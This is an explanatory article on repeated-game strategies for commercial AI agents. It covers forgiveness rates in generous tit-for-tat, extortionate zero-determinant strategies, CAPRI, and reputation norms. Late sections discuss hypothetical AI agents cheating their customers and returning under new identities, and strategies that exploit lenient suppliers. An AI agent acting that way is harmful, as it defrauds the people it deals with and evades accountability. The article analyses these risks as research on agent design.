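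The models above have both sides move at once, but in many commercial dealings one side pays and then the other delivers. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* examines players who take turns and remember one round. When errors occur, every stable cooperative strategy has to randomise, cooperating after mutual defection at a rate that depends on the payoffs and the error rate. Calculated forgiveness therefore still matters when players alternate, although none of these strategies is stable in the stricter evolutionary sense, and cooperation often evolves less readily than in simultaneous play.

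### Why an agent can stay well below the ceiling

A small amount of forgiveness produces most of the gain in cooperation. With a 1% error rate, raising q from 0 to 0.1 increases long-run cooperation by about 41 percentage points. Raising it from 0.1 to 1/3 adds another 6 points, and raising it from 1/3 to the ceiling adds only about 1. That last increase also raises a permanent defector's total from 12 to about 20, and the agent's loss from 4 to nearly 7. A shop that wants to keep good suppliers without paying bad ones therefore has little reason to raise q above 1/3.

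An agent at the ceiling also gives its counterpart no reason to cooperate. The counterpart earns the same whatever it does, because the cost it saves by defecting equals the benefit it loses later. Game theorists call this kind of strategy an equalizer. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) identifies every symmetric equilibrium among strategies that react only to the last move, for games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to both payoffs. The paper also simulates a donation game with an extra, moderately cooperative action, exposing each type of equilibrium to random rival strategies. Rivals displaced equalizers more often than any other type. When full cooperation had a high payoff, the most common strategies were those that fully cooperate with themselves and leave defectors worse off.

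An agent needs more caution when its counterparts judge by recent results. Glynatsi and colleagues studied learners who compare only the payoffs from their last round. To these learners, a defector looks successful whenever its last defection met with cooperation. If they always copy whoever did better, cooperation is stable only when this happens less than half the time, which requires q to be below 1 − 1/(2δ). This limit is 0.44 for δ = 0.9 and never exceeds one half, however large b is. An agent with q = 1/3 is safe with both kinds of learner, while one with q = 0.6 is safe only if counterparts compare total earnings.

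### Forgiving bots in a mixed population

When bots always cooperate, the other players can get a higher payoff from defecting than from reciprocating. Lowering the bots' forgiveness rate removes this effect. In the same error-free population as before, a share *a* are bots, a share *x* play tit-for-tat and the rest defect, but the bots now forgive only at rate *q*.

A tit-for-tat player still averages (a + x)(b − c) per round. A defector now receives b from a bot in only a share q of rounds, for an average of aqb. Tit-for-tat players therefore do better when

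x > a[qb/(b − c) − 1].

When q = 1, this gives the earlier threshold of ac/(b − c). When q is below 1 − c/b, the right-hand side is negative, so reciprocators do better however few they are. In a long relationship, 1 − c/b is also the highest rate at which a bot can forgive and still give its counterparts a reason to cooperate. A bot that stays below this rate therefore also gives reciprocators an advantage in the population as a whole.

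With b = 3, c = 1, bots at 20% of the population and tit-for-tat players at only 5%, the average payoffs per round are these:

| Bots' forgiveness rate (q) | Tit-for-tat player | Defector | Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| **1/3** | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| **2/3** | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

In this population, which is mostly defectors, bots at the ceiling only break even, while bots with q = 1/3 make money for their principals.

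In shorter relationships, forgiving bots can help reciprocators get established. With δ = 0.9, unconditional cooperators at 20% of the population raised the minimum share of reciprocators from 5.6% to 15.6%. If those bots have q = 1/3 instead, there is no minimum, because they are reliable partners for the first few reciprocators, who would otherwise lose too much to defectors in opening rounds. This works for any q up to about 0.48. Between 0.48 and the ceiling, reciprocators need a small minimum share, because tit-for-tat loses its first round with every defector.

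### Whether evolution and learning lead to generous tit-for-tat

The theorists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund asked whether a population would adopt generous tit-for-tat without anyone designing it to. According to Discover, their first simulations favoured generous strategies only because a faulty random number generator produced tit-for-tat too often. Once they corrected the fault, defection won every time until they started with about 1% tit-for-tat players. Tit-for-tat then drove out the defectors, but because it handled errors badly, it lost ground to more forgiving strategies. They published the finding in 1992.

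*Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) reproduced this result with 121 strategies, Axelrod's payoffs and at least a 1% chance of either move. Defectors led at first, but tit-for-tat had nearly eliminated them by the 250th generation, and strategies with q = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 then took over in turn. However, a strategy in the model could survive at any share above zero. The eventual winner fell to less than a trillionth of its original share before recovering, so a real population would have needed hundreds of trillions of members for it to survive.

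Grim then placed the players on a grid of 10,000 cells, where each played its neighbours and copied the most successful one. In the first version, the forgiving strategies often died out early and q = 0.1 usually won. When he kept introducing new strategies, the winners had forgiveness rates of about 0.5 or 0.6. Further tests suggested an optimum near two-thirds, twice the classic value of 1/3. No single player using another strategy could invade a population with q = 1/3, but small clusters of more forgiving players could. Less forgiving players could establish themselves in populations with q up to two-thirds, but not take over.

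This result does not raise the ceiling on forgiveness for an individual agent. With Axelrod's payoffs, a counterpart facing an agent with q = 2/3 still gains by defecting. Very forgiving strategies do well on the grid because they can spread even while some of the agents using them are being exploited, but a principal cares about what its own agent loses.

Too much forgiveness can also undo cooperation over time. Forgiveness can drift upwards, just as unconditional cooperators can drift into a tit-for-tat population, until it passes the ceiling and defectors return. In simulations by Glynatsi and colleagues with 100 players, this cycle limited average cooperation to 52% when b was three times c, but cooperation reached 98% when b was ten times c. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) also found that populations typically lose cooperation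 when reciprocators drift into being too lenient. Larger populations with more varied strategies overcame this problem. Cooperation prevailed nearly all the time in populations of 1,000 under strong selection, with between 0.5% and 5% of players trying a random strategy at each update. The variety slowed the drift towards unconditional cooperation.

Designers can set an agent's forgiveness rate, but repeated retraining could cause the same drift. An agent that meets only cooperative counterparts in testing performs slightly better the more it forgives, because it repairs more errors. The designer couldn't tell from these results that the agent had passed the ceiling, so tests need to include some counterparts that defect.

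Learning agents adjust their own strategies instead of copying others. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulated 2,500 agents with strategies spread evenly over all values of p and q. At each step, every agent changed its strategy in the direction that most increased its own payoff against the whole population. With b twice c, the agents ended up always defecting when they all learned at the same rate, but approached generous tit-for-tat, with q close to the ceiling of 0.5, when some learned much faster than others.

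Forgiveness collapsed in both cases, because at first it mostly benefited defectors. Fast learners also stopped returning cooperation, but some slow learners were still returning it when forgiveness reached its minimum. If enough agents return cooperation, cooperating becomes worthwhile again. Forgiveness then recovers until it is so common that a few agents start to exploit it, and the others respond by forgiving slightly less. When Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat, the populations always recovered if their learning rates varied but never if the rates were uniform.

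Small random variations in learning also led uniform populations to cooperate, but two such learners trained only against each other still ended in mutual defection. Developers who train identical agents in pairs should therefore not expect them to discover generous tit-for-tat, even though all the agents would be better off using it. It would be safer to build in the forgiveness rate or train agents within a large, varied population.

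### What the agent has to estimate

The model gives an exact ceiling, but a deployed agent does not know the numbers that determine it. The value b is what the counterpart gains from the agent's cooperation, and c is what the counterpart's own cooperation costs it. A purchasing agent, for example, rarely knows a wholesaler's margins. The relevant δ is the counterpart's expectation of further business, which may be lower than the agent's.

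A low forgiveness rate leaves more room for mistaken estimates. For each rate, the table shows the lowest continuation probability at which cooperation still pays when b is three times c, and the lowest ratio of b to c at which it pays when δ is 0.9:

| Forgiveness rate (q) | Lowest safe δ | Lowest safe b/c |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| **0.1** | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| **1/3** | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| **0.6** | 0.83 | 2.8 |

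An agent with q = 0.1 tolerates almost the same range of conditions as tit-for-tat. An agent with q = 0.6 becomes exploitable if relationships last five rounds on average instead of ten. No forgiveness rate deters a wholesaler that has privately decided to close next week, because its true δ is zero. However, a forgiving agent is more likely to place another order after the first missed delivery.

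If every round is alike and q is below the true ceiling, a counterpart gains nothing by learning q, because its best response is still to cooperate every time. But real orders differ in size. Suppose the present order would cost the wholesaler 2 to fulfill instead of 1, while the next is worth the usual 3 to it. With δ = 0.9, a wholesaler that defects now loses an expected 2.7 in the next round if the agent plays tit-for-tat, but only 1.8 if q is 1/3. A wholesaler that knows q would therefore cooperate on ordinary orders and defect on those that cost it more than 1.8. The agent can prevent this by forgiving less when more is at stake. The ceiling for the large order would be 0.26.

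Counterparts must also be unable to predict which defections the agent will forgive. If it overlooked a failure on every third order, a wholesaler could defect on only those orders and lose nothing. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. Discover reports that it would have won Axelrod's first tournament but came 24th in the second, where some programs exploited it by defecting every other round. A random draw avoids this problem, provided the counterpart cannot see the result in advance or persuade the agent to draw again.

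People may exploit what they know about an agent's strategy less than the theory assumes. In an early experiment, *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies*, people played a prisoner's dilemma against a computer that reciprocated only part of the time. Those who knew more about its strategy cooperated more, even when cooperation was not their best response. Software agents that calculate their best response would defect in those cases, so disclosing q is probably riskier with them than with people.

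## The case for agents that can never be outscored

Even when an agent's forgiveness rate is below the ceiling, a counterpart that keeps defecting outscores it. The counterpart would have earned more by cooperating, but that doesn't help the principal if the counterpart never realizes this. Some theorists therefore look for agents that no counterpart can outscore.

This requirement is appealing for an agent that acts for someone else, because the agent has no money of its own to be generous with. It also involves less guesswork than the ceiling on forgiveness. In the donation game, whoever has defected more often is ahead by b + c for each extra defection, so an agent only has to keep count of both players' defections to stay level.

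### Partners and rivals

Hilbe and colleagues sort most of the well-known strategies into partners and rivals. A rival always earns at least as much as its counterpart. A partner earns R per round with a copy of itself. A counterpart can never earn more than R against a partner, and can earn R only if the partner does too. Always-defect is a rival, and the unconditional cooperator is neither a partner nor a rival. Generous tit-for-tat is a partner if its forgiveness rate is below the ceiling, so a counterpart can outscore it but cannot exploit it.

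No strategy can be both a partner and a rival if the relationship has a finite expected length. A partner has to cooperate in the first round, because otherwise it would earn less than R with a copy of itself. But with b = 3 and c = 1, a counterpart that always defects takes a lead of 4 in that round, which the partner can never win back. A rival therefore cannot be the first to cooperate, so two rivals that meet earn nothing, while two partners would earn 20 each.

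Tit-for-tat comes closest to being both a partner and a rival. A counterpart can never get more than one defection ahead of it, so the counterpart's lead in score never exceeds 4, which is 0.4 per round over ten rounds and 0.004 over a thousand. In a game that never ends, the lead averages zero per round and tit-for-tat is both, but only if nobody makes mistakes. With errors, two tit-for-tat players cooperate half the time. Murase and Baek say the difficulty is having to forgive accidental defections and punish malicious ones without knowing the other side's intention.

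In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, rivals prevailed in small populations and short games, while partners prevailed in large populations with long relationships. A player in a small group can get ahead by holding the others back, even if this lowers its own score.

### Strategies that fix the ratio of the scores

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a kind of rival that gives its counterpart a reason to cooperate, one of a family they called zero-determinant strategies. Each strategy in the family fixes a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the counterpart does. An extortionate strategy's gain above P, the payoff for mutual defection, is a fixed multiple of the counterpart's gain. A generous strategy's loss relative to mutual cooperation is a fixed multiple of the counterpart's loss.

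Suppose an extortionate agent in the donation game cooperates with probability 5/7 after its counterpart cooperates, and never after its counterpart defects. If the counterpart cooperates in a share s of rounds, the agent cooperates in 5s/7 of them. The agent then averages 3s − 5s/7 = 16s/7, and the counterpart averages 15s/7 − s = 8s/7, half as much.

The generous twin of this agent is generous tit-for-tat with q = 2/7. It falls short of 2 by 16(1 − s)/7 and its counterpart by 8(1 − s)/7, so the agent bears twice the loss. The average payoffs per round are these, with the agent's first:

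| Counterpart cooperates in | Extortionate agent | Generous agent |
|---|---|---|
| **All rounds** | 2.29 and 1.14 | 2.00 and 2.00 |
| **Half of rounds** | 1.14 and 0.57 | 0.86 and 1.43 |
| **No rounds** | 0 and 0 | −0.29 and 0.86 |

A counterpart that switches from always defecting to always cooperating gains 1.14 per round against either agent, so a counterpart that cares only about its own score should cooperate fully with both. At any level of cooperation, the extortionate agent earns 0.29 more than the generous one. The generous agent does better only if counterparts cooperate with it at least 12.5 percentage points more often.

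These figures assume an endless game. In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, Dimou and McAvoy (2025) calculated how long a relationship must last to make such control possible. When another round follows with probability δ, the extortionate agent has to open by defecting and then return cooperation with probability 5/(7δ). Since that probability cannot exceed 1, δ must be at least 5/7, which means an average of 3.5 rounds. More modest demands need longer relationships. An agent needs an average of more than 21 rounds to guarantee itself 10% more than its counterpart, and no agent can enforce exact equality in a symmetric game of finite length. Dimou and McAvoy also proved that longer memory adds nothing to this kind of control. In the donation game, a strategy that reacts only to the counterpart's last move can enforce any linear relation that any other strategy can.

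### Extortion against people

People sometimes refuse to cooperate even when cooperating would earn them more. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students played 60 rounds against extortionate or generous programs, and were not told that they faced a program. The extortionate programs outscored the students as intended, but earned about €0.20 per round, compared with €0.24 for the generous ones. Students cooperated with extortionate programs in 34% of rounds and with generous programs in 68%. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs refused to cooperate at all.

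A student who cooperated 10% less with a strongly extortionate program lost about €0.011 per round and cost the program €0.029. More than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. By cooperating with a generous program, people could get both equality and the highest possible payoff, but with an extortionate one they had to choose between the two.

Extortion earned more than generosity when the games were long and people knew they were playing a computer. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) matched 256 students against the strongly extortionate or strongly generous program from the earlier experiment. The games lasted 60 or 500 rounds, and only half of the students knew they were playing a computer. In the 500-round games with informed students, extortion averaged 2.94 per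 round and generosity 2.26, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. The students cooperated about equally often with both programs, in 68% and 65% of rounds. The two programs tied in short games with informed students, and generosity earned more whenever students did not know they were playing a computer.

Commercial AI agents may deal with the same people for a long time, and those people often know they are dealing with a machine, so the long games with informed students are probably the better guide. But the students lost more from extortion than the program gained. Given the ratios the programs enforced, students averaged roughly 1.65 against extortion and 2.75 against generosity. They also had nobody else to play with, whereas a shop's customers and suppliers can usually leave.

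Extortion may be easier for an agent that can replace its counterparts. In an experiment that Hilbe and colleagues describe in their review of partners and rivals, some players could replace a partner every ten rounds. These players learned to keep their partners cooperating while cooperating much less themselves. Rewarding players for being more competitive also makes extortion harder to discipline, according to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*. Developers who train language models to resist defectors should therefore be wary of rewarding the models for how far they outscore their counterparts.

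### Why generosity wins in large populations

Extortion spreads poorly by imitation because two extortionate agents defect against each other. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated populations of 100 players with b = 3 and c = 1. Populations that began with extortionate strategies evolved towards generous ones. When players could adopt any strategy based only on the previous round, evolution favoured generosity in all but very small populations. The larger populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than expected by chance.

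The winners were only moderately generous. Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if no newcomer can replace it more often than by chance. When payoffs only weakly affect imitation, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust in a population of N players if its counterpart's loss from any failure to cooperate is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) times its own. For generous tit-for-tat with b = 3 and c = 1, the forgiveness rate can therefore be at most 0.24 in a population of 10 and 0.28 in a population of 100. This limit approaches 2/7 as the population grows, so the classic rate of 1/3 is slightly too forgiving to be robust, though well below the ceiling for an individual agent.

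These results describe one population whose members all play and copy one another. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) found that extortion cannot be the outcome of evolution in such a population. Its prospects improve significantly when the two players belong to separate populations, especially if the extorting population changes more slowly than the other. A firm's agents and its customers are separate populations, and the firm can hold its agents' strategy fixed while customers adapt. The success of generosity in large populations is therefore weaker evidence about commercial agents than it appears.

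### Friendly rivalry and the CAPRI strategy

Murase and Baek looked for "friendly rivals", strategies that are both partners and rivals even when moves sometimes go wrong. A friendly rival returns to full cooperation with a copy of itself after an error, and no counterpart can outscore it in the long run. Among strategies that never randomise, none that remember only one round meet both conditions, but eight of the 65,536 that remember two rounds do. With three rounds of memory, about 7 trillion of the 18 quintillion strategies qualify, or about one in 2.6 million.

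The friendly rival that Murase and Baek single out is CAPRI, named after the initials of its five rules:

1. Cooperate if both sides cooperated in each of the last three rounds.
2. Accept punishment after defecting by mistake, by cooperating while the other side retaliates.
3. Punish a defection from mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate again.
4. Recover cooperation when either side cooperates after mutual defection.
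5. Defect in every other situation.

To "punish" here is to withhold cooperation for one round. Suppose a buyer and a seller both use CAPRI and have been cooperating until the seller defects by mistake:

| Round | Buyer | Seller | Rules that apply | Payoffs (buyer, seller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Cooperates | Defects by mistake | Rule 1 for both, but the seller slips | −1, 3 |
| **2** | Defects | Cooperates | Buyer punishes, seller accepts | 3, −1 |
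| **3 to 5** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Rules 2 and 3 complete the repair | 2, 2 |
| **6 onwards** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Rule 1, since the error is out of memory | 2, 2 |

Each side earns 2 over the first two rounds instead of 4, and neither finishes ahead. The error lowers their combined score by 4. In a long relationship between two agents that each forgive one defection in three, an error lowers it by an average of 6.

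If the seller keeps defecting instead, the buyer defects from round 2 onwards and loses only 1. The seller can restore cooperation later by cooperating once while the buyer defects. In that round the seller loses 1 and the buyer gains 3, which cancels the seller's original lead.

The guarantee against being outscored holds for any payoffs where R > P, T > S and 2R > T + S. It also holds against counterparts with any length of memory, even if they know the agent's rules in advance. A firm could therefore publish its agent's strategy, whereas a forgiving agent has to keep its random draws unpredictable.

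However, Murase and Baek prove the guarantee only for two players in an endless game, as the rate of execution errors approaches zero. In a game of finite length, a permanent defector beats CAPRI by 3 to −1, just as it beats tit-for-tat. If CAPRI cooperates by accident during mutual defection, rule 4 makes it cooperate again in the next round, so the defector benefits twice. With 1% errors, the defector's lead grows by about 0.08 per round, far less than the roughly 1.3 per round it would gain against an agent with q = 1/3.

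CAPRI's main weakness is that it reliably repairs cooperation only with counterparts that follow the same rules. If a seller playing tit-for-tat defects by mistake, the buyer retaliates and the seller responds with another defection. Rule 5 then applies, and both sides are defecting by the fourth round after the error.

A lenient counterpart fares even worse. For example, a supplier that overlooked one missed payment from a CAPRI agent could expect no more payments. Suppose CAPRI defects by mistake and the other side keeps cooperating. None of the first four rules covers this case, so CAPRI defects again. Against an unconditional cooperator, it goes on defecting until two more errors fall close together, which takes thousands of rounds on average at a 1% error rate. Until then, CAPRI earns 3 per round and the cooperator loses 1.

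Murase and Baek chose strategies that outscore unconditional cooperators, because otherwise such cooperators could multiply and make the population vulnerable to defectors. That may be a good reason in an evolutionary model, but a firm would struggle to justify such a strategy to the supplier. An agent that uses one is exploiting its counterpart by the definition used here.

CAPRI nevertheless did very well in simulations against strategies that react only to the last move, across a wide range of population sizes and payoffs. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, later simulated a much larger choice of strategies. They found that friendly rivals mattered little when everyone played everyone else, since an ordinary partner or rival was usually good enough. Friendly rivals became dominant when players dealt only with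 their own group but sometimes copied outsiders, because a strategy then had to be strict enough to survive within its group and cooperative enough for the group to do better than others.

### How much it costs to be behind

The main criticism of this approach is that a principal should care about its own earnings, and that scoring below a counterpart does no harm if both do well. In the donation game, each extra act of cooperation puts an agent 4 points further behind, but only 1 point of that is its principal's loss, and the other 3 are the counterpart's gain.

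An agent can lose much more by refusing to fall behind than by falling behind. Over a million rounds with a tit-for-tat supplier and a 1% error rate, an agent that forgives one defection in three finishes nearly 40,000 behind the supplier. But it earns about 880,000 more than it would have by playing tit-for-tat itself and finishing level.

Defenders of the guarantee can reply that small losses add up when a firm's agents handle millions of dealings. Suppose suppliers defect in 5% of rounds because they have noticed that the agent often forgives defections. Forgiving a third of these defections costs the principal almost 17,000 over a million rounds and puts the suppliers 67,000 ahead. The principal might well want to recover the 17,000, but it is less than 1% of the agent's earnings of 1.88 million.

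The reply is stronger when many counterparts never cooperate, because a forgiving agent loses about a third of a point per round to each of them. But strict tit-for-tat earns more than the forgiving agent in the long run only when nearly three-quarters of counterparts never cooperate, assuming the rest play tit-for-tat and 1% of moves go wrong.

Earning less than the counterpart matters when the counterpart is also a competitor. If two firms trade with each other and compete for the same few customers, the one that earns more from the trade can use the money to undercut the other. This situation resembles the small populations in which rivals do well. In most purchasing, the supplier's profit doesn't harm the buyer in this way.

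A principal worried about accumulating losses could instead limit how far the agent may fall behind any one counterpart, and have it stop forgiving at that point. The limit would have to rise over time, because honest mistakes also leave a forgiving agent behind. With a 1% error rate and a tit-for-tat supplier, these mistakes put the agent one more defection behind about every 110 rounds.

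## The case for judging counterparts by reputation

Forgiving at a calculated rate cannot deter a seller that the agent will never meet again. But the seller will probably deal with somebody else, and it still has something to lose if the next buyer hears how it behaved. Indirect reciprocity relies on this by having the agent treat a counterpart according to how that counterpart has treated others.

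Suppose 50 firms trade in randomly matched pairs, and two firms that have just traded have a 20% chance of trading with each other again. Cooperating gives the partner a benefit of b = 3 at a cost of c = 1. Direct reciprocity can't sustain cooperation here, because it requires the chance of the same pair trading again, δ, to be above 1/3. But each firm has a 92% chance of trading again with someone in the market. If the next partner would refuse to cooperate with a known defector, a firm that defects saves 1 now and loses an expected 2.8 later.

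### Image scoring and standing

The simplest reputation rule is image scoring. A party's score rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects, and others cooperate only with parties whose scores are high enough. But the rule ignores whom the party defected against, so an agent that refuses to cooperate with a known cheat damages its own score as much as if it had cheated an honest firm. In the market of 50, refusing saves the agent 1 and costs it 2.8. It would do better to cooperate with the cheat, and if every agent does so, cheats go unpunished.

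Standing rules solve this problem by excusing a justified refusal. The table compares image scoring, in a simplified version with only good and bad ratings, with two rules that take the other party's reputation into account:

| What the agent does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates with a good party** | Good | Good | Good |
| **Refuses a good party** | Bad | Bad | Bad |
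| **Cooperates with a bad party** | Good | Good | Bad |
| **Refuses a bad party** | Bad | Good | Good |

The theorists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all 4,096 rules based on the latest act and both parties' reputations, with each party rated either good or bad. Eight of them, including simple standing and stern judging, sustain cooperation and are now called the "leading eight". Under all eight, a party that refuses to help a good one earns a bad rating, while a good party can refuse a bad one and stay good. The eight differ on whether helping a bad party is acceptable.

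Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone shares one public record. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) keeps that assumption and identifies every norm that is evolutionarily stable when actions or assessments can go wrong. But these norms need more information than image scoring does. To judge whether a buyer was right to refuse a wholesaler, an observer must know the wholesaler's reputation at the time, which depends on whom the wholesaler had refused.

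### Generous Scoring

A rule that looks only at a party's latest act can also work if it forgives at the right rate. Schmid and colleagues call this rule Generous Scoring. It rates a party as good after every act of cooperation, and after a defection with probability

q = 1 − {[1 + (n − 2)δ] / [1 + (n − 2)(1 − 2ε)]} × c/(δb),

where n is the number of parties and ε is the chance that an outsider misreads what someone did.

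The formula works like the ceiling for generous tit-for-tat, except that it uses the chance of another deal with anyone, not just the same partner. In the market of 50, that chance is 0.92. If 5% of reports are wrong, the next partner's information is about 90% as useful as perfect information. Under strict scoring, cooperating now then brings expected later benefits of 3 × 0.92 × 0.90, or about 2.5. Forgiving 60% of defections reduces this to about 1, the cost of cooperating.

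This balance also removes the flaw in image scoring, because an agent that refuses a cheat now saves as much as it loses through the damage to its reputation. If everyone forgives less than this, an agent loses more than it saves by refusing a cheat, and if everyone forgives more, it gains by defecting against honest parties. The table shows this forgiveness rate for a market of 50, alongside the ceiling for agents that use only their own, error-free experience. "None" means that cooperation is unsustainable even without forgiveness.

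| Reports that are wrong | Own experience, δ = 0.2 | Reputation, δ = 0.2 | Own experience, δ = 0.9 | Reputation, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | None | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| **5%** | None | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| **30%** | None | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| **35%** | None | None | 0.63 | None |

Reputation can therefore sustain cooperation among firms that seldom meet twice, where direct reciprocity cannot. But if outsiders misread 30% of dealings, an agent can forgive only about one defection in eight. When the error rate exceeds (1 − c/b)/2, which is one third with these payoffs, reputation loses its advantage and needs a higher δ than direct experience does to sustain cooperation. This limit disappears if an agent misreads its own dealings as often as outsiders do, and reputation can then sustain cooperation wherever direct experience can.

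Reputation is less useful with regular partners. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) shows that reputation permits more forgiveness than direct experience only when δ is below 1 − 2ε. When δ is 0.9, this requires that fewer than 5% of reports be wrong.

### Private opinions and two kinds of forgiveness

Without a shared record, the leading eight work poorly when agents make errors. Suppose a buyer misreads a wholesaler's delivery as a failure and marks the wholesaler as bad. The buyer then refuses to deal with it and considers the refusal justified. A second buyer, who still thinks well of the wholesaler, sees the refusal as unjustified and marks the first buyer as bad. One misreading has damaged two reputations, and anyone who acts on either opinion can spread the disagreement further. *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning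 and biases* describes how such errors lead to a cascade of bad reputations and eventually to defection.

In their study of generosity, Schmid and colleagues measured this drift by simulating 90 players. A third followed one of the leading eight norms, a third always cooperated, and a third always defected. With 5% perception errors, the norm's followers rated one another as bad 11.6% of the time, more than twice the error rate.

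Forgiveness might seem the obvious remedy, but its effect depends on what the agent forgives. In action forgiveness, the agent still rates the counterpart as bad but sometimes cooperates with it anyway. In assessment forgiveness, the agent sometimes rates the counterpart as good despite conduct it would normally condemn. Schmid and colleagues tried each with a probability of 5%:

| | Norm's followers rate one another as bad | They rate defectors as good |
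|---|---|---|
| **No errors, no forgiveness** | 0% | 0% |
| **5% errors, no forgiveness** | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| **5% errors, action forgiveness** | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| **5% errors, assessment forgiveness** | 12.5% | 13.9% |

Assessment forgiveness made matters worse because it is private. An agent that decides to think well of a defector disagrees with everyone else about that defector, and may condemn others for refusing to cooperate with it. An act of forgiveness is visible, so it doesn't create the same hidden disagreement. An agent that wants to give a supplier with a bad record another chance should place a small order and keep the supplier's rating unchanged until the supplier delivers.

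Even action forgiveness achieved little when players could change strategy by imitation. With b = 5 and c = 1, populations defected unconditionally 65.8% of the time when the norm included no forgiveness, 67.0% with action forgiveness and 78.6% with assessment forgiveness. Only one of the eight norms benefited from action forgiveness, and defection was still the most common outcome. Under such norms, an agent that forgives someone with a bad reputation loses c and may also lose its own good reputation.

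Finer ratings make forgiveness more useful. In *Generosity and the Emergence of Forgiveness in the Donation Game*, Griffiths and Oren replaced good and bad with scores from −5 to +5, so that one misread act lowers a score by only one point. Generous actions and generous assessments then both raised average payoffs, and the actions helped more. Their game was more favourable to cooperation, since each donation gave the recipient ten times what the donor lost, but *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* also found that graded scores can stabilise cooperation.

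Griffiths and Oren also let agents evolve their own forgiveness rules, which favoured parties with good records. Under the most lenient rule, an agent always forgave a party with a score of 5, but forgave one with a score of 3 about 30% of the time and one with a score of 0 5% of the time. These rules helped, but less than forgiving everyone at a fixed rate of 5%. Griffiths and Oren suggest that the fixed rate did better because it also reached parties with low scores.

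### Other games and combined strategies

Generous Scoring relies on the donation game being additive, meaning that the value of one side's cooperation does not depend on what the other side does. In real trade it often does, as when a machine is worth more to a buyer whose other supplier delivers the parts for it. Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025) proved in *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* that outside additive games, rules that react only to a party's latest act cannot sustain cooperation through reputation if there are errors and more than two players. A player who tracks behaviour across several pairs can always do better by deviating from such a rule.

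The remedy is to consider what both sides did in the counterpart's latest deal, so that an agent can distinguish a wholesaler that failed a paying customer from one that refused a customer who had not paid. Hübner and colleagues proved that strategies with this much memory can sustain full cooperation in every two-player social dilemma, if δ is high enough and errors are rare enough. The result holds whether agents rely on direct experience, reputation or any mixture of the two, even when opinions are private. With Axelrod's payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) and no errors, δ must be above 1/2 for direct experience, but only above 1/50 for reputation in a group of 50.

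This proves that stable strategies exist but does not show that agents would learn them. The strategies in the proof are equalizers, like generous tit-for-tat at its ceiling, so rivals can gradually displace them.

Schmid and colleagues showed that if mixing direct experience with reputation can sustain cooperation in the donation game, then either generous tit-for-tat or Generous Scoring can do so alone. In their simulations, players came to rely on reputation when they met only occasionally and reports were reliable, and on their own experience when they met often. Reputation did worse when players frequently tried random strategies, because players who cooperate by reputation earn high payoffs only when they are common.

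Pal and colleagues added a third kind of reciprocity, in which players pass on to the next person the treatment they received from the last. This is a poor rule for a purchasing agent, since it would punish one supplier for another's failure. It also leaves almost no room for forgiveness. In a group of 50 with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the ceiling on forgiveness is about 0.04, compared with 0.63 for direct experience. When players could choose among all three kinds and rarely experimented, adding the third kind usually reduced cooperation. Players who passed on good treatment could spread among direct reciprocators, but defectors then exploited them.

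### Cheap new identities

Reputation deters a cheat only if the cheat cannot escape its record. Suppose a seller in the market of 50 can defect, abandon its name and return as a trusted newcomer. Defecting saves it 1, so reputation deters it only if a new identity costs more than 1. If new identities are free, buyers have to limit their trust in newcomers. By the same calculation as for forgiveness, they can cooperate with a newcomer at most 64% of the time, even if every report is accurate. Honest newcomers then receive less cooperation because other sellers might cheat.

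Software makes it very easy to create new identities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 human principals, or almost 90 agents per person.

A good reputation can be a reason to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation attracts business. The agent can serve its customers honestly for a fee, or cheat once, keep a share of the money they entrusted to it, and start again under a new identity. In the paper's numerical example, an honest agent earns a fee of 6% of the business it handles, while one that cheats can keep 70%.

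If reputations change very slowly, whether an agent does better by staying honest or by cheating depends mainly on how much it values future income. If it values next period's income at 95% of income now, the stream of honest fees is worth 120% of one period's business, so it does better by preserving its reputation. At 90%, the fees are worth only 60%, less than the 70% it can take by cheating. In that case, with the paper's default cost of starting again, cheating becomes the better choice once the agent's business exceeds about 45% of its maximum. A buyer that sends its largest orders to the best-rated sellers may therefore be giving them a reason to cheat.

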